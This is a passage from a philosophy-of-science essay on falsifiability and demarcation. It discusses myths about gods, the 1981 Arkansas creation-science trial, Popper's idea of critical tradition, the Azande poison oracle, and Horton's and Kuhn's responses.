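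A theology could be hard to vary, though. Suppose that Neptune has a body, causes storms only where he is, and swims at a fixed speed. Two storms 300 miles apart would then have to be at least a certain number of hours apart, and a speed that sailors worked out from one pair of storms would have to fit all the others. This Neptune would be more like an undiscovered animal than the god of the priests. The theory would qualify for testing under Deutsch's criterion, and storms on the same afternoon in distant seas would soon refute it.

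### Spreading the probability

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can explain much of this. Suppose there are ten possible patterns of seasons in the southern hemisphere, such as the same as in the north, the opposite, or none at all. A storyteller can adapt the Demeter myth to any of them, so "Demeter causes the seasons" gives each pattern a probability of 0.1. The tilt theory gives opposite seasons a probability of 0.99. If someone initially considers the two explanations equally probable, learning that Australia has its summer during the northern winter changes the odds to 0.99 to 0.1 in favour of the tilt. The probability of the Demeter explanation falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

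The storyteller's own version, in which the warmth goes south, fits the news perfectly, as the tilt theory does. But before the news it was only one of ten versions of the myth, so it had a tenth of the myth's 50 per cent, or 5 per cent. The news raises its probability to about 9 per cent. This is the same result as before, so the freedom to vary the myth counts against his explanation either way.

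Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "precision" to mean how far an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes. They measure it by the average logarithm of the probability the explanation gives to the data, assuming the explanation is true. With logarithms to base 2, the adaptable Demeter scores −3.3 and the tilt theory about −0.1. A theory that gave one outcome a probability of 1 would score 0.

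In an online discussion, *David Deutsch*, readers of Deutsch's (2009) talk *A new way to explain explanation* argued about what "hard to vary" means. One concluded that it just means "lacking unnecessary details", since each extra detail makes a story less probable. Another replied that "Everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details and is still too easy to vary. A Bayesian can accept both points. Adding an unnecessary god to a theory lowers its probability before any evidence comes in, and a claim that fits all behaviour gains little probability from observing any particular behaviour.

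Bradley thinks that Bayesians can incorporate everything Deutsch adds to Popper. Deutsch rejects the Bayesian approach. He denies that science aims at probable theories, and points out that "Gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" explains nothing, however probable it may be. This is a good reason not to equate a theory's value with its probability, but we can still use probabilities to compare the axial tilt explanation of the seasons with the Demeter myth.

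The Bayesian reading also has limits, though narrower ones. The number ten was arbitrary, and a hundred possible patterns would have made the myth look much worse, so the problem of measuring variation returns. The reading also does not penalise swapping details that make no difference to the predictions. If ghosts can replace Neptune, each specific story becomes less probable, but the general claim that some spirit punishes ships that skip the sacrifice does not.

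A calendar can predict the seasons precisely without explaining them. If it stated that the southern seasons run six months behind the northern ones, it would predict them as precisely as the tilt theory does, but it would not apply to Mars. The tilt theory implies that any planet with a similar tilt also has seasons, opposite in its two hemispheres. Mars is tilted by about 25 degrees, and its northern ice cap grows while the southern one shrinks.

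## Whether a refuted theory about gods is still science

The Demeter myth ruled out a summer in Australia during the Greek winter, so it was falsifiable, and it is false. Under Popper's logical criterion, it is therefore a refuted empirical theory, like Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Many people find this absurd. They would call Bohr's model science that turned out to be wrong, but not the Demeter myth.

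In 1981 a similar question about the creator described in Genesis came before an American court. The side that opposed teaching about this god in biology lessons relied on Popper.

### Creation science on trial

In March 1981 Arkansas adopted Act 590, which required schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to what its supporters called creation science. Plaintiffs led by William McLean, a Methodist minister, sued the state's board of education. The philosopher Michael Ruse, one of their expert witnesses, explains in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* (2021) why the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a philosopher. The creationists had studied Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists do not move from one basic framework, or paradigm, to another by reason and evidence alone. They called evolution and creation two paradigms and concluded that schools had no good reason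 to prefer either. The plaintiffs' lawyers looked to Popper, Kuhn's best-known opponent, for a reason to prefer evolution.

Ruse told the court that a believer who says "God is love" will still say it after an earthquake. By contrast, he said, evolution would be refuted by fossils showing mammals in extremely old rocks, then none for billions of years, then mammals again. Yet in 1974 Popper himself had called Darwin's theory a "metaphysical research programme" that could not be falsified. He later changed his mind about natural selection, but the creationist Duane Gish had already used Popper's definition to argue that neither evolution nor creation was a scientific theory.

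Judge William Overton struck down the Act. His opinion, the U.S. District Court's *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982), listed five essential characteristics of science: it is guided by natural law, explains by reference to natural law, is testable against the empirical world, reaches only tentative conclusions, and is falsifiable. Overton wrote that sudden creation "from nothing" depends on supernatural intervention and is neither testable nor falsifiable.

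He was right about that claim taken alone, but the Act defined creation science by six claims, and some of them forbid a good deal:

| Claim in the Act | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The universe, energy and life began suddenly, from nothing | no observation |
| Mutation and natural selection are not enough to produce all living kinds from one organism | no single observation |
| Living things change only within the limits of their original kinds | nothing, until someone lists the kinds |
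| Humans and apes have separate ancestors | the same broken genes in both, if a creator would not copy faults |
| A worldwide flood helps to explain the Earth's geology | desert dunes with animal tracks, between layers that creationists attribute to the flood |
| The Earth and living kinds began fairly recently | more yearly layers in an ice sheet than the Earth has had years |

The second claim is odd because biologists partly agree with it. Two of the plaintiffs' scientists testified that mutation and natural selection do not account for all significant evolutionary change, because chance also plays a part. The third claim doesn't rule out anything definite, since one defence witness thought there might be between 100 and 10,000 kinds.

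The last two claims are quite testable in the form creationists usually gave them. According to the Center for Inquiry (1983), creationists held that God made the universe six to ten thousand years ago and that the flood laid down essentially all sedimentary rock. Researchers have counted about 60,000 yearly layers of ice in Greenland. Joining claims with "and" keeps everything each claim forbids, so the combined theory is falsifiable if any part of it is.

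Overton avoided this result for the age of the Earth by writing that "relatively recent inception" had no scientific meaning. Yet when he rejected a complaint that the Act was too vague, he found that the phrase meant 6,000 to 20,000 years. He also cited the state's own witness, Chandra Wickramasinghe, who said that "no rational scientist" would believe the Earth was less than a million years old. A claim that the evidence rules out so firmly must be falsifiable.

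### Testable, tested and false

The philosopher Larry Laudan made this objection in 1982. He thought Overton had probably reached the right verdict, but for the wrong reasons. In his view, schools should decide what to teach by asking whether the evidence is better for evolution than for creation.

Laudan extended the argument in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983). Under Popper's criterion, he wrote, flat-earthers, faith healers, astrologers and people who search for the Loch Ness monster are all scientific if they can name some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. Most such views "can be tested, have been tested, and have failed those tests". Because a view must be testable to fail a test, refuting it shows that it is scientific by Popper's criterion.

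Laudan did not think degrees of testability would help. He objected that Popper can compare the testability of two theories only when one entails the other, and no one expects physics to entail astrology. Here Laudan overlooks Popper's comparison by dimension, although that works only for theories about the same sort of observation. His other point is harder to answer. Even if general relativity is more testable than astrology, it doesn't follow that astrology is less worthy of belief.

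Ruse replied that the US Constitution forbids the state to promote religion but does not forbid schools to teach bad science, so the plaintiffs had to show that creation science was religion and not merely false. This was good courtroom strategy, but *Creationism on Trial*, an article written almost twenty years later, shows that Overton did not need this argument. He had two other sufficient grounds, since the Act's supporters wanted to advance religion and teachers could not have obeyed the Act without entangling the state in religious judgements. *Creationism on Trial* argues that even on the question of the Act's effect, Overton needed only to find that creation science was not good science, because teaching it would then do nothing for science and could advance only religion.

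The article suggests that Overton really meant good science. This reading makes sense of his remark that the separate ancestry of humans and apes "refers to no scientific fact or theory", but his comments on Wickramasinghe's belief that comets had seeded the Earth with life count against it. Overton noted that scientists did not generally accept this belief, yet he said that it met the essential characteristics of science. He seems to have had a looser standard in mind than good science, and creation science meets at least part of it.

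Ruse also argued that nobody can classify a theory from "marks on paper". "The Earth is flat" is falsifiable for someone who will accept that ships on the horizon show their masts first, but not for someone who dismisses every such report as an optical illusion. The Creation Research Society required its members to affirm that Genesis was historically and scientifically true, so Ruse thought no evidence would make them give up their belief in the flood.

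Popper had also conceded that logical form alone does not settle whether a system is empirical. But on this view the sentence "A flood laid down these rocks" is scientific when a geologist tests it and religious when a member of the Society defends it. Creationists are also somewhat less rigid than Ruse suggested, since they have revised a great deal to keep the flood. Ruse himself reports that they now admit the Ark was too small for every living species. They say it carried "kinds", which have since evolved into today's species by natural selection.

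### Light that began its journey halfway

Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, thinks that Laudan and Ruse were each partly right, because whether creationism is falsifiable depends on which auxiliary hypotheses are combined with it. The Andromeda galaxy, which people can see without a telescope, is about 2.5 million light years away. If light has always travelled at its present speed and the universe is 10,000 years old, no light from Andromeda can have reached us. So creationism combined with standard physics is falsifiable and false, as Laudan held.

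Some creationists explain how we can see distant stars in a young universe by saying that God created their light already on its way to us. No observation of the sky could then refute the claim that the universe is young, and the explanation by itself rules out no new observations. It also implies that we can see events that never happened. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away. If the universe is 10,000 years old, that explosion never took place, and God created light containing a record of it.

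Intelligent design, the movement that followed creation science, removed the falsifiers more thoroughly. Its supporters claim only that some intelligent designer is responsible for certain complex features of nature. Lutz points out that they leave the designer's aims and abilities open, so for any designer who would probably make what we see, one can imagine another who probably would not. The claim therefore makes no observation more or less probable. Creationists who moved from a young Earth to an unnamed designer replaced a refuted theory with an untestable one. Under Popper's logical criterion they left science, even though their new theory no longer conflicts with the geological evidence.

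### The flat earth and the Academy

Norton concludes from cases like these that falsifiability is generally too easy to achieve. In the nineteenth century, for example, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason described the Earth as a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. This theory makes very definite predictions about southern voyages.

Cape Town and Buenos Aires are each about 13,800 kilometres from the North Pole, and about 77 degrees of longitude separate them. If the disc shows distances from the pole correctly, as Gleason's map does, the straight line between the two ports is

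2 × 13,800 × sin(38.4°) ≈ 17,100 kilometres.

On a globe the distance is about 6,900 kilometres, so any captain who made the crossing could refute the flat-earth theory. Rowbotham and Gleason collected reports from sailors who had got into difficulties in the far south and used them as evidence against the globe.

Norton asks whether we should now count the flat earth as falsified science, alongside Newton's physics. He thinks the two obviously differ, because Newton's theory fit the available evidence when it was proposed, whereas Rowbotham's flat-earth theory contradicted centuries of evidence. Norton says the same of dowsing, which remains testable however often it fails.

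Norton's next example is the US National Academy of Sciences, which announced in 1999 that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested" and was not science. Supporters of intelligent design replied in 2005 that their claims would be refuted by a realistic series of working steps through which evolution could have produced the rotating motor that drives some bacteria. In 2008 the Academy described such steps for the motor and for the eye. Norton concludes that by falsifying the claims, the Academy had admitted they were falsifiable.

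This is fair about the flood and the young Earth, but less fair about the designer. The series of steps refutes the claim that evolution could not have built the motor, but not the claim that a designer built it, since a designer could make something that evolution could also have made. A series of possible steps is also not a potential falsifier in Popper's sense, because it does not report an event at a particular place and time. The Academy could therefore have called the designer untestable and the argument for the designer wrong without contradicting itself.

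Norton also thinks that the Academy's respect for falsifiability distorted its account of evolution. Its 2008 book defined science by testable explanations and predictions, and prominently presented *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with some features of land animals, as a successful prediction. According to Norton, biologists mostly learn about the past by collecting traces and working out what they support, not by predicting. He is right that much of the evidence came without a prediction. But the finders of *Tiktaalik* chose to search rocks about 375 million years old because they expected such an animal there. A historical science can also rule out discoveries as well as events, and finding Ruse's misplaced mammals would be a real refutation of evolution.

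### Support instead of falsifiability

Norton would replace the test with a judgement of how strongly the evidence supports each proposal. He puts the conservation of energy and the periodic table at the top of the scale. Below them are parts of cosmology, such as the nature of dark matter, and then new conjectures, which is where atomic theory stood until the nineteenth century. Refuted theories, such as the chemistry of earth, air, fire and water, are at the bottom. He sees no sharp line anywhere on the scale and thinks that placing a theory on it takes detailed knowledge of the field.

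Norton still finds a lack of falsifiability useful as a warning sign. If nothing could refute a proposal, evidence may not bear on it at all, or its defenders may be evading a refutation that has already happened. In both cases, he thinks the underlying fault is the proposal's poor relation to the evidence.

Popper could not accept this because he thought evidence never supports a theory. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had argued that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. Experience cannot justify this assumption, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Most philosophers of Popper's time looked for a way around this problem, but Popper accepted Hume's conclusion and tried to describe science without such inferences. In his account, scientists guess, deduce predictions from their guesses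 and discard the guesses that fail. Observation then affects a theory only by refuting it, so it cannot affect a theory that nothing could refute.

Norton calls this principled but imprudent. He thinks Hume's problem arises from treating induction as a set of universal rules, like those of deduction, when it depends on facts about the subject. For example, one sample of bismuth that melts at 271°C is good evidence about all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element are alike in this respect, but one lump of wax is much weaker evidence about all wax. Popper would ask what supports the claim that samples of an element are alike, and the only answer is more evidence of the same kind. Scientists may be able to accept that, as Norton says they do, but it explains why Popper would not have felt refuted.

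Inductive support does not separate science from non-science either. Laudan points out that we have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and much weaker evidence for many of the assumptions of cosmology. If support made a claim scientific, carpentry would be more scientific than cosmology. Laudan accepted this. He wanted people to stop asking whether a belief is scientific and ask only whether it is well founded.

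### Excluding gods by rule or by record

Two of Overton's five characteristics of science require it to follow natural law. They seem to exclude claims about the flood and the storm-sending Neptune, whether or not those claims are testable. Ruse defended this kind of exclusion with the example of the miracle of the loaves and fishes, an event outside natural law. He concluded that the story is not science, but did not infer that it is false.

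Robert Pennock, a philosopher who testified against intelligent design at a 2005 trial in Pennsylvania, also treats the exclusion as a ground rule of scientific method. He argues that a being not bound by natural laws could bring about any result, so no experiment can control for it. If we could understand its powers through natural knowledge, it would not be supernatural.

The rule-bound Neptune is a problem for the rule against supernatural explanations, because he is testable. If his regularity makes him part of nature, the rule does not exclude him, and if he is still supernatural, then some supernatural beings are testable. Pennock's argument works against a god who might do anything, but falsifiability already excludes that god. Law (2020), in *How to tell science from pseudoscience*, adds that the supernatural is a poor guide to what is pseudoscience, since many pseudosciences, such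 as the belief in a flat earth, do not involve it.

In *How Not to Attack Intelligent Design Creationism* (2010), the philosophers Maarten Boudry, Stefaan Blancke and Johan Braeckman argue instead that scientists should leave gods out because natural explanations have succeeded again and again and supernatural ones have not. On their view, scientists can provisionally ignore the supernatural, as they ignore other ideas with a poor record. The neuroscientist Yonatan Fishman had argued in 2009 that scientists can test supernatural claims, and that schools should omit the ones the evidence does not support, whatever people call them.

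Exclusion by record has a practical advantage, because believers object strongly to the rule. Meyer (1994), in *The Use and Abuse of Philosophy of Science*, reports that the philosopher J. P. Moreland argued that nobody has a good reason to bar God's creative acts from science in advance. Someone who relies on the record can agree, and then ask for the evidence. Relying on the record also allows for unexpected evidence. If the patients who were prayed for in the trial had recovered much faster than the others, a strict follower of the rule would have had to say that doctors could learn nothing about God from it. Lutz suggests that supporters of intelligent design might look for evidence such as messages on stone that nobody has touched, or a designer who answers questions.

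The supernatural's record of failure is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to reclassify the successes as natural. The lunar theory of the tides had roots in astrology, and some of Newton's critics thought that attraction across empty space was occult. Once these ideas worked, people counted them as physics. If every confirmed power is called natural, supernatural explanations will always fail by definition. It is safer to base the argument on particular hypotheses, such as the divine causes that people once gave for lightning and plague, each of which was replaced by a better explanation.

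Popper could not predict that the next theory about a god will fail because earlier ones were refuted, since that would be induction, which he rejected. His principles require him to consider each new testable theory about a god, which makes him more open to believers' claims than most of the scientists who quote him.

### Definitions with several criteria

Philosophers lost interest in demarcation for a while after Laudan declared the problem dead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* describes a recent revival. Interest returned partly because Laudan had asked for too much. He thought that we couldn't call one thing scientific and another unscientific without a single set of conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. Lutz shows that the two judgments don't require the same conditions. We need a sufficient condition for science to call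 something scientific, and a necessary condition to call something unscientific, but these may be different. If testability is necessary, we can call the bare claim "A god exists" unscientific without defining science completely.

That leaves the gods who pass the test, and for them many philosophers now combine several criteria. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, quote Sven Ove Hansson's definition of science as the practice that gives us the most reliable statements available at the time about nature, ourselves and our societies. Hansson calls a claim pseudoscientific if it meets three conditions:

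1. It concerns a subject that science covers.
2. It is so unreliable that nobody should trust it.
3. It belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

Creation science meets all three of Hansson's conditions. The theory of a rule-bound Neptune meets the first, because it is about what causes storms, and the second, because careless crews arrive safely every week. Whether it meets the third depends on how the priest uses it. It is a myth and not a pseudoscience if he tells it as a story at a festival and lets sailors consult the weather forecast, but if he demands that the harbour master replace the forecast with it, he is in the position of the Arkansas creationists. Hansson's definition can therefore separate myth from pseudoscience where Popper's criterion cannot, but it relies mostly on the second condition, which is a judgement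 about evidence and close to what Norton and Laudan wanted.

Whether a false theory counts as science also depends on when it is proposed. In 1695 the English naturalist John Woodward argued that Noah's flood had dissolved the Earth's surface and that the material had then settled with the heaviest at the bottom. Rock layers do not generally lie in that order, so the theory is false. Woodward was nevertheless a serious investigator with one of the better fossil collections in Europe, and most historians would call his theory early geology. The same theory would have been pseudoscience in 1981. In a paper on creation science, R. G. A. Dolby found that the usual criteria do not clearly settle whether it is science, partly because it resembles respectable eighteenth-century science.

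The criteria in a list also need to be weighed against each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* suggests that "science" can be defined only by family resemblance, meaning that the sciences share various features but no single feature is common to all of them. This fits how people use the word, but it will not settle a dispute with someone who values different features. Overton had five criteria, and critics still argue about whether creation science failed three of them or all five. Bárdos and Tuboly conclude that philosophers should pay more attention to the attitudes of the people involved and less to rigid rules of method.

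### Popper's best reply

Popper could answer Laudan by separating demarcation, which concerns what a claim forbids, from corroboration, which concerns how the claim has done in tests. Calling a theory "empirical" classifies it without endorsing it, so the term can reasonably apply to the Demeter myth, the young Earth and the flat Earth. These are empirical theories that have failed, and nobody should teach them as true. On this account, Popper agrees with Laudan that creationism has been refuted, whereas Overton called it unfalsifiable.

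The reply removes the apparent paradox and shows that the classification is useful because it tells doubters in advance whether an observation could refute a claim. Someone who doubts that the Earth is young can count layers of ice, but no observation could count against the bare god claim, so someone who doubts it needs a different kind of argument.

Newton's theory and the flat-earth theory have the same score today on Popper's measure of corroboration, which gives every refuted theory the lowest possible score. Popper can still answer Norton's comparison between them by looking at their scores at different dates. By 1800 Newton's theory had passed many severe tests, while Rowbotham's flat-earth theory had failed before he published it. Popper also wanted to say that some false theories are nearer to the truth than others. But in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that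 his definition of nearness to the truth never ranks one false theory above another, so he could not use it here.

If a refuted theory is still scientific, the word "scientific" loses the authority that people usually want from it. The plaintiffs in Arkansas needed the word to keep a doctrine out of schools, and it cannot do that under Popper's classification. The word also covers Laudan's mitre joint, along with most of what carpenters and sailors know. Popper could accept this, since he was proposing a convention about empirical statements, not describing university departments. But his line then separates statements that observation can refute from those it cannot, and calling all the refutable ones "science" invites the confusion that Laudan complained of.

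Laudan wanted a reason to believe one theory rather than another, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that corroboration does not provide one. On his view, corroboration only describes how a theory did in past tests and gives no rational support to its predictions. Suppose a captain in Cape Town is loading food for a voyage to Buenos Aires. The flat map predicts a distance of 17,100 kilometres, but earlier crossings have refuted it, so the captain can reject it by deduction once he accepts the reports. But he must also reject the theory that the Earth was round until last night and is flat from now on, and that theory fits every past observation, as does the version of Newton's laws that expires at the end of the year.

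Popper advised people to act on the best-tested theory, but past tests do not distinguish this theory from the theory that the Earth will stay round. If a priest announced that Neptune would start sinking careless ships tomorrow, Popper would surely have dismissed the claim, perhaps by asking what problem it was meant to solve and why the change should come tomorrow. The priest would have to answer those questions, because the answers can't be found in the form of his claim or its record of tests.

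## Critical discussion as the difference between science and myth

In "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", a lecture from 1948, Popper argued that science differs from older myths because people question its explanations. Early Greeks who saw a rough sea and said that Poseidon was angry already had an explanation, and Popper even thought it easier to understand than one about friction between air and water. But a priest has to explain why Poseidon should start sinking ships tomorrow only if somebody is free to ask him. The first Greek philosophers also told stories, which Popper was content to call myths too, but they introduced the custom of discussing them. A storyteller passed on his account and invited his listeners to find fault with it or tell a better one. Popper called this custom a "second-order tradition" because it concerns what people do with the stories they inherit.

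In his view, the custom gradually changes the stories. A listener who wants to criticise a myth about the planets has a reason to watch the planets, and the next storyteller then has to account for what the listener saw. Popper thought this was why scientific theories came to look so different from religious myths. He did not think that scientists get their theories by collecting observations. Popper said that if someone spent a lifetime writing down everything he saw and left the notebook to the Royal Society, the Society might keep it as a curiosity but would learn nothing from it.

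### Thales and Anaximander

Homer called Poseidon the earth-shaker, and many Greeks blamed the god for earthquakes. Thales, who lived in the trading city of Miletus in the early sixth century BC, reportedly taught that the earth floats on water like a ship and that earthquakes happen when the water rocks it.

This account leaves out the god, but by the logical criterion it is hardly better than blaming Neptune after an earthquake. Nobody could see the water under the earth, so the earthquake was the only evidence that the water had moved. Still, people could argue with the account. The Roman writer Seneca later objected that a ship never rocks at one end only, so every earthquake should shake the whole earth.

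Thales' pupil Anaximander taught that nothing holds the earth up. It stays where it is because it is equally far from everything else and so has no reason to move in any particular direction. Popper suggested in his 1958 address "Back to the Presocratics" that Anaximander reached this idea by criticising his teacher. If the earth needs water to support it, the water needs a support too, and so on without end. Popper considered the free-floating earth one of the boldest ideas in the history of thought, and observation had not suggested it. Observation misled Anaximander about the earth's shape. He thought it was a drum with people living on one flat end, presumably because the ground looks flat.

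One objection to Anaximander's theory is that the sun and moon are sometimes on the same side of the earth, with nothing opposite to balance them. He seems to have met it by supposing that they are holes in two enormous wheels full of fire, 27 and 18 times the size of the earth. The wheels surround the earth, and only the holes are visible. He put the stars on wheels nearer than the moon's. Anyone with good eyesight can refute that part, because the moon sometimes passes over a bright star and hides it. Popper did not think such errors made the theory unscientific, and he took the same view of Bohr's model of the atom.

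Popper was most impressed that Anaximander had apparently contradicted his famous teacher, Thales, while Thales was still alive, and that no ancient source mentions a quarrel. He contrasted this with the school Pythagoras founded in southern Italy, which guarded its founder's doctrine. According to one story, a member named Hippasus drowned at sea for revealing that certain square roots are irrational. In a school like that, anyone with a new idea has to present it as what the master really meant. Popper concluded that Thales must have encouraged his pupils to improve on his teaching.

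Popper had little evidence for this conclusion. No writing by Thales survives, and Aristotle, who supplies much of the evidence, lived more than two centuries later. So few records remain that the absence of a reported quarrel is almost no evidence that there wasn't one. Popper admitted that he was guessing, and the classicist G. S. Kirk replied in 1960 that Popper had misread the early Greeks because of a mistaken view of scientific method.

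The evidence is better for Xenophanes because some of his verses survive. He wrote that Ethiopians give their gods flat noses and black skin, that Thracians give theirs blue eyes and red hair, and that horses would draw gods like horses if they could draw. He also wrote that nobody will ever know the certain truth about the gods. Xenophanes believed in one god, so someone with a critical attitude can still talk about gods.

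Popper also said that, to his knowledge, people had invented the critical tradition only once. That is doubtful. In the first century AD, the Chinese philosopher Wang Chong attacked the belief that Heaven kills the wicked with thunderbolts when it is angry. He argued that lightning must be fire because it scorches its victims' hair and skin. One critic does not prove a lasting tradition, but Wang Chong was answering the same kind of story as the Greeks, and he had better evidence than Thales did.

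### The poison oracle of the Azande

If Popper is right, we would expect people outside the critical tradition to pass on their myths without testing them. The best-known case is the Azande of central Africa, whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. He reported that they saw witchcraft as an ordinary part of life and reacted to it with anger rather than awe. To find out who was bewitching them, they consulted an oracle called *benge*.

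The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes a 1927 photograph in which an operator holds a fowl's beak and pours in poison while another man questions the poison. The Azande consulted the oracle away from their homes, partly for secrecy and partly to protect it from witchcraft. Another museum entry says that the poison comes from the root of a creeper and resembles strychnine, and that the Azande treated the oracle as their highest authority.

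In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande checked the answers of their poison oracle. Suppose a man asks the poison to kill a fowl if his neighbour has bewitched him. If the fowl dies, he gives poison to a second fowl and asks the oracle to spare it if the first answer was true. If the first fowl lives, he asks the oracle to confirm its answer by killing the second. The answer counts only if one fowl dies and the other lives.

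The last column of the table shows how often each result would occur if the poison killed 60 per cent of all fowls at random.

| First fowl | Second fowl | What the Azande conclude | How often, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dies | lives | the neighbour is guilty | 24% |
| lives | dies | the neighbour is innocent | 24% |
| dies | dies | the oracle has contradicted itself | 36% |
| lives | lives | the oracle has contradicted itself | 16% |

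By chance, then, the answers would conflict 52 per cent of the time. Any death rate would produce conflicts at least half the time, provided it was the same for both fowls. If the oracle were reliable, its answers should almost never conflict. Anyone who counted the conflicts could therefore use the second consultation as a good test of the oracle.

When the poison oracle gave conflicting answers, the Azande might say that someone had gathered the wrong creeper, that the poison was too old, that the operator had broken a taboo, that ghosts were angry or that a witch had interfered. By Popper's rule on auxiliary hypotheses, some of these explanations are worse than others. Blaming the age of the poison implies that fresh poison will give conflicting answers less often, whereas blaming an unknown witch implies nothing that anyone could check.

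The Azande did sometimes test a suspect batch of poison by asking it an absurd question, such as whether the questioner would spear the moon that day. If the fowl died, which meant yes, they concluded that the poison was bad. An experimenter today would call this a control. The Azande criticised particular answers and batches, but not the belief that good poison can detect witches.

The Azande may also have had practical reasons to keep using the poison oracle. The economist Peter Leeson argues that it settled minor conflicts between neighbours efficiently because it worked like a coin toss that both sides accepted. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle for a time and found it as satisfactory as any other method. But a coin toss can settle a quarrel without revealing who is guilty, so the oracle's usefulness is no evidence that the poison detects witches.

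### Gods as theoretical entities

Robin Horton, a British anthropologist who lived in Nigeria, argued in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967) that the Azande's belief in witches does not explain their failure to question the oracle. He held that gods and spirits can serve the same purpose as atoms. They are theoretical entities, unseen things that people use to connect events that otherwise seem unrelated. For example, the Kalabari of the Niger Delta thought that ancestors send sickness to people who wrong their relatives. This belief connects illness with family quarrels, and Horton thought that Western doctors were only beginning to appreciate how real the connection was. He wrote that one can be "unscientific or scientific in either idiom", the personal one of gods and spirits or the impersonal one of atoms.

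Horton thought the main difference was how aware people are of alternatives to their own theories. Someone who knows of no other way to understand the world can't treat a failed prediction as a reason to change theories. When a missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his old gods, the man asked whether the missionary's god really wanted people to climb to the top of a tall palm tree and let go.

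The theories also made failure easy to explain. In Kalabari thought, at least four kinds of spirit could cause much the same illnesses. If an offering to the ancestors did not cure a patient, another diviner could say that a water-spirit had caused the illness. If each kind of spirit had caused a different illness, a failed cure would have counted against a definite belief. Horton suggested that people did not develop theories this open to refutation because they were anxious about losing the ones they had. If he was right, a habit of avoiding criticism can reduce a theory's potential falsifiers, so the two criteria are less separate than they look.

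Horton also explained the Greek case better than an appeal to Thales' character does. When people pass on beliefs only by word of mouth, they can alter them without noticing, but with written records they can see that their ancestors believed something else. In cities such as Miletus, people with different beliefs lived side by side, and several early philosophers probably travelled widely. Xenophanes' verses about Ethiopian and Thracian gods show what a Greek could learn by comparing the beliefs of different peoples.

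Knowing about alternatives is not enough to make people critical. The Pythagoreans lived in Greek trading cities too, and the Arkansas creationists knew that evolution was an alternative. Horton recognised that people often respond to a rival view by persecuting those who hold it or trying to convert them. His theory therefore needs something more, such as a custom of answering rivals with arguments, which is close to what Popper proposed.

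Other critics questioned the comparison itself. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that African folk beliefs should be compared with Western folk beliefs, not with Western science. Horton had partly anticipated him by saying that most Western laymen accept atoms on the authority of scientists, just as a young villager accepts what the elders teach. Keita (2007), in *Horton Revisited*, accepts that empirical and early scientific thought in Africa resembles modern science, but denies that traditional religion does. Horton's own fieldwork gives some support to this denial, since he reported that the Kalabari also turned to their gods for companionship and entertainment. Belief in a god who serves those purposes can continue however many predictions fail. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* mentions a different complaint, by the anthropologist Eva Gillies, that Evans-Pritchard made Zande society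 look more self-correcting and stable than it was.

Horton later gave up his simple contrast between closed and open societies. In *Tradition and modernity revisited*, first published in 1982, he accepted that traditional thinkers often borrow and revise ideas. He now contrasted people who think their ancestors left them the best available knowledge with people who expect knowledge to improve. He also distinguished societies whose members work from a shared theory from those in which rival theories compete. This version fits the Azande better, because they could imagine that an oracle might be wrong, but no rival group was trying to show that all oracles were wrong.

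### When the two criteria disagree

Suppose the priests of the rule-bound Neptune in one harbour record the weather on every voyage, invite the captains to look for exceptions, and give up the rule after several careless ships return in calm weather. They have treated a falsifiable claim as Popper thought scientists should, so by both criteria they are doing science, even though the claim is about a god.

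A schoolmaster might make his pupils recite Newton's laws and expel anyone who asks about Mercury's orbit. The laws would have just as many potential falsifiers as before, but nobody at the school could ever learn from one. The theory would still be empirical even though it was taught dogmatically, so whether this is science depends on whether we judge it by falsifiability or by critical discussion.

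A discussion can also be critical when its claims are not falsifiable. Theologians have argued for centuries about whether God could have made a different world. They have raised serious objections to one another's views and sometimes changed their minds, but no observation could decide the question. Popper could not exclude such debates from science by demanding observations at every step, because Anaximander's argument against Thales did not use any. He still needs falsifiability to separate science from theology of this kind.

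But the social criterion, unlike the logical one, allows for criticism by argument as well as by test. A captain can expose a weakness in the story before any ship has sailed by raising Deutsch's objection that ghosts would explain the storms equally well. Priests who have to answer him cannot simply replace each failed rule with another arbitrary one.

### Does ordinary science depend on criticism?

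Thomas Kuhn thought that Popper had the history almost backwards. In a paper for a 1965 meeting in London, published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), he accepted Popper's description of the early Greeks but said it described philosophy. Philosophers still argue about fundamentals, whereas astronomers and students of optics had largely stopped by the Hellenistic period and begun solving puzzles within a theory they all accepted. Kuhn concluded that it is "the abandonment of critical discourse that marks the transition to a science".

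Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that accepts the prevailing theory without testing it. For example, a researcher who suspects that something in his rats' diet has made them fat will test that guess but take the rest of biology for granted. If the guess fails, his colleagues think less of the guess, or of him, but not of biology. Scientists question the theory itself only during occasional crises.

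This resembles the reasoning of the Azande, who blamed the poison or the operator and never the oracle. Kuhn needed another way to tell science from myth, and his discussion of astrology in the same paper supplies one. Astrologers made predictions that failed and had explanations ready, such as a small error in the recorded time of birth, but they could not turn these failures into problems to work on. An astronomer who predicted a planet's position wrongly could adjust the theory or measure again, and then see whether the next prediction was better. A Zande who blames an unknown witch for contradictory results from two fowls has nothing comparable to try.

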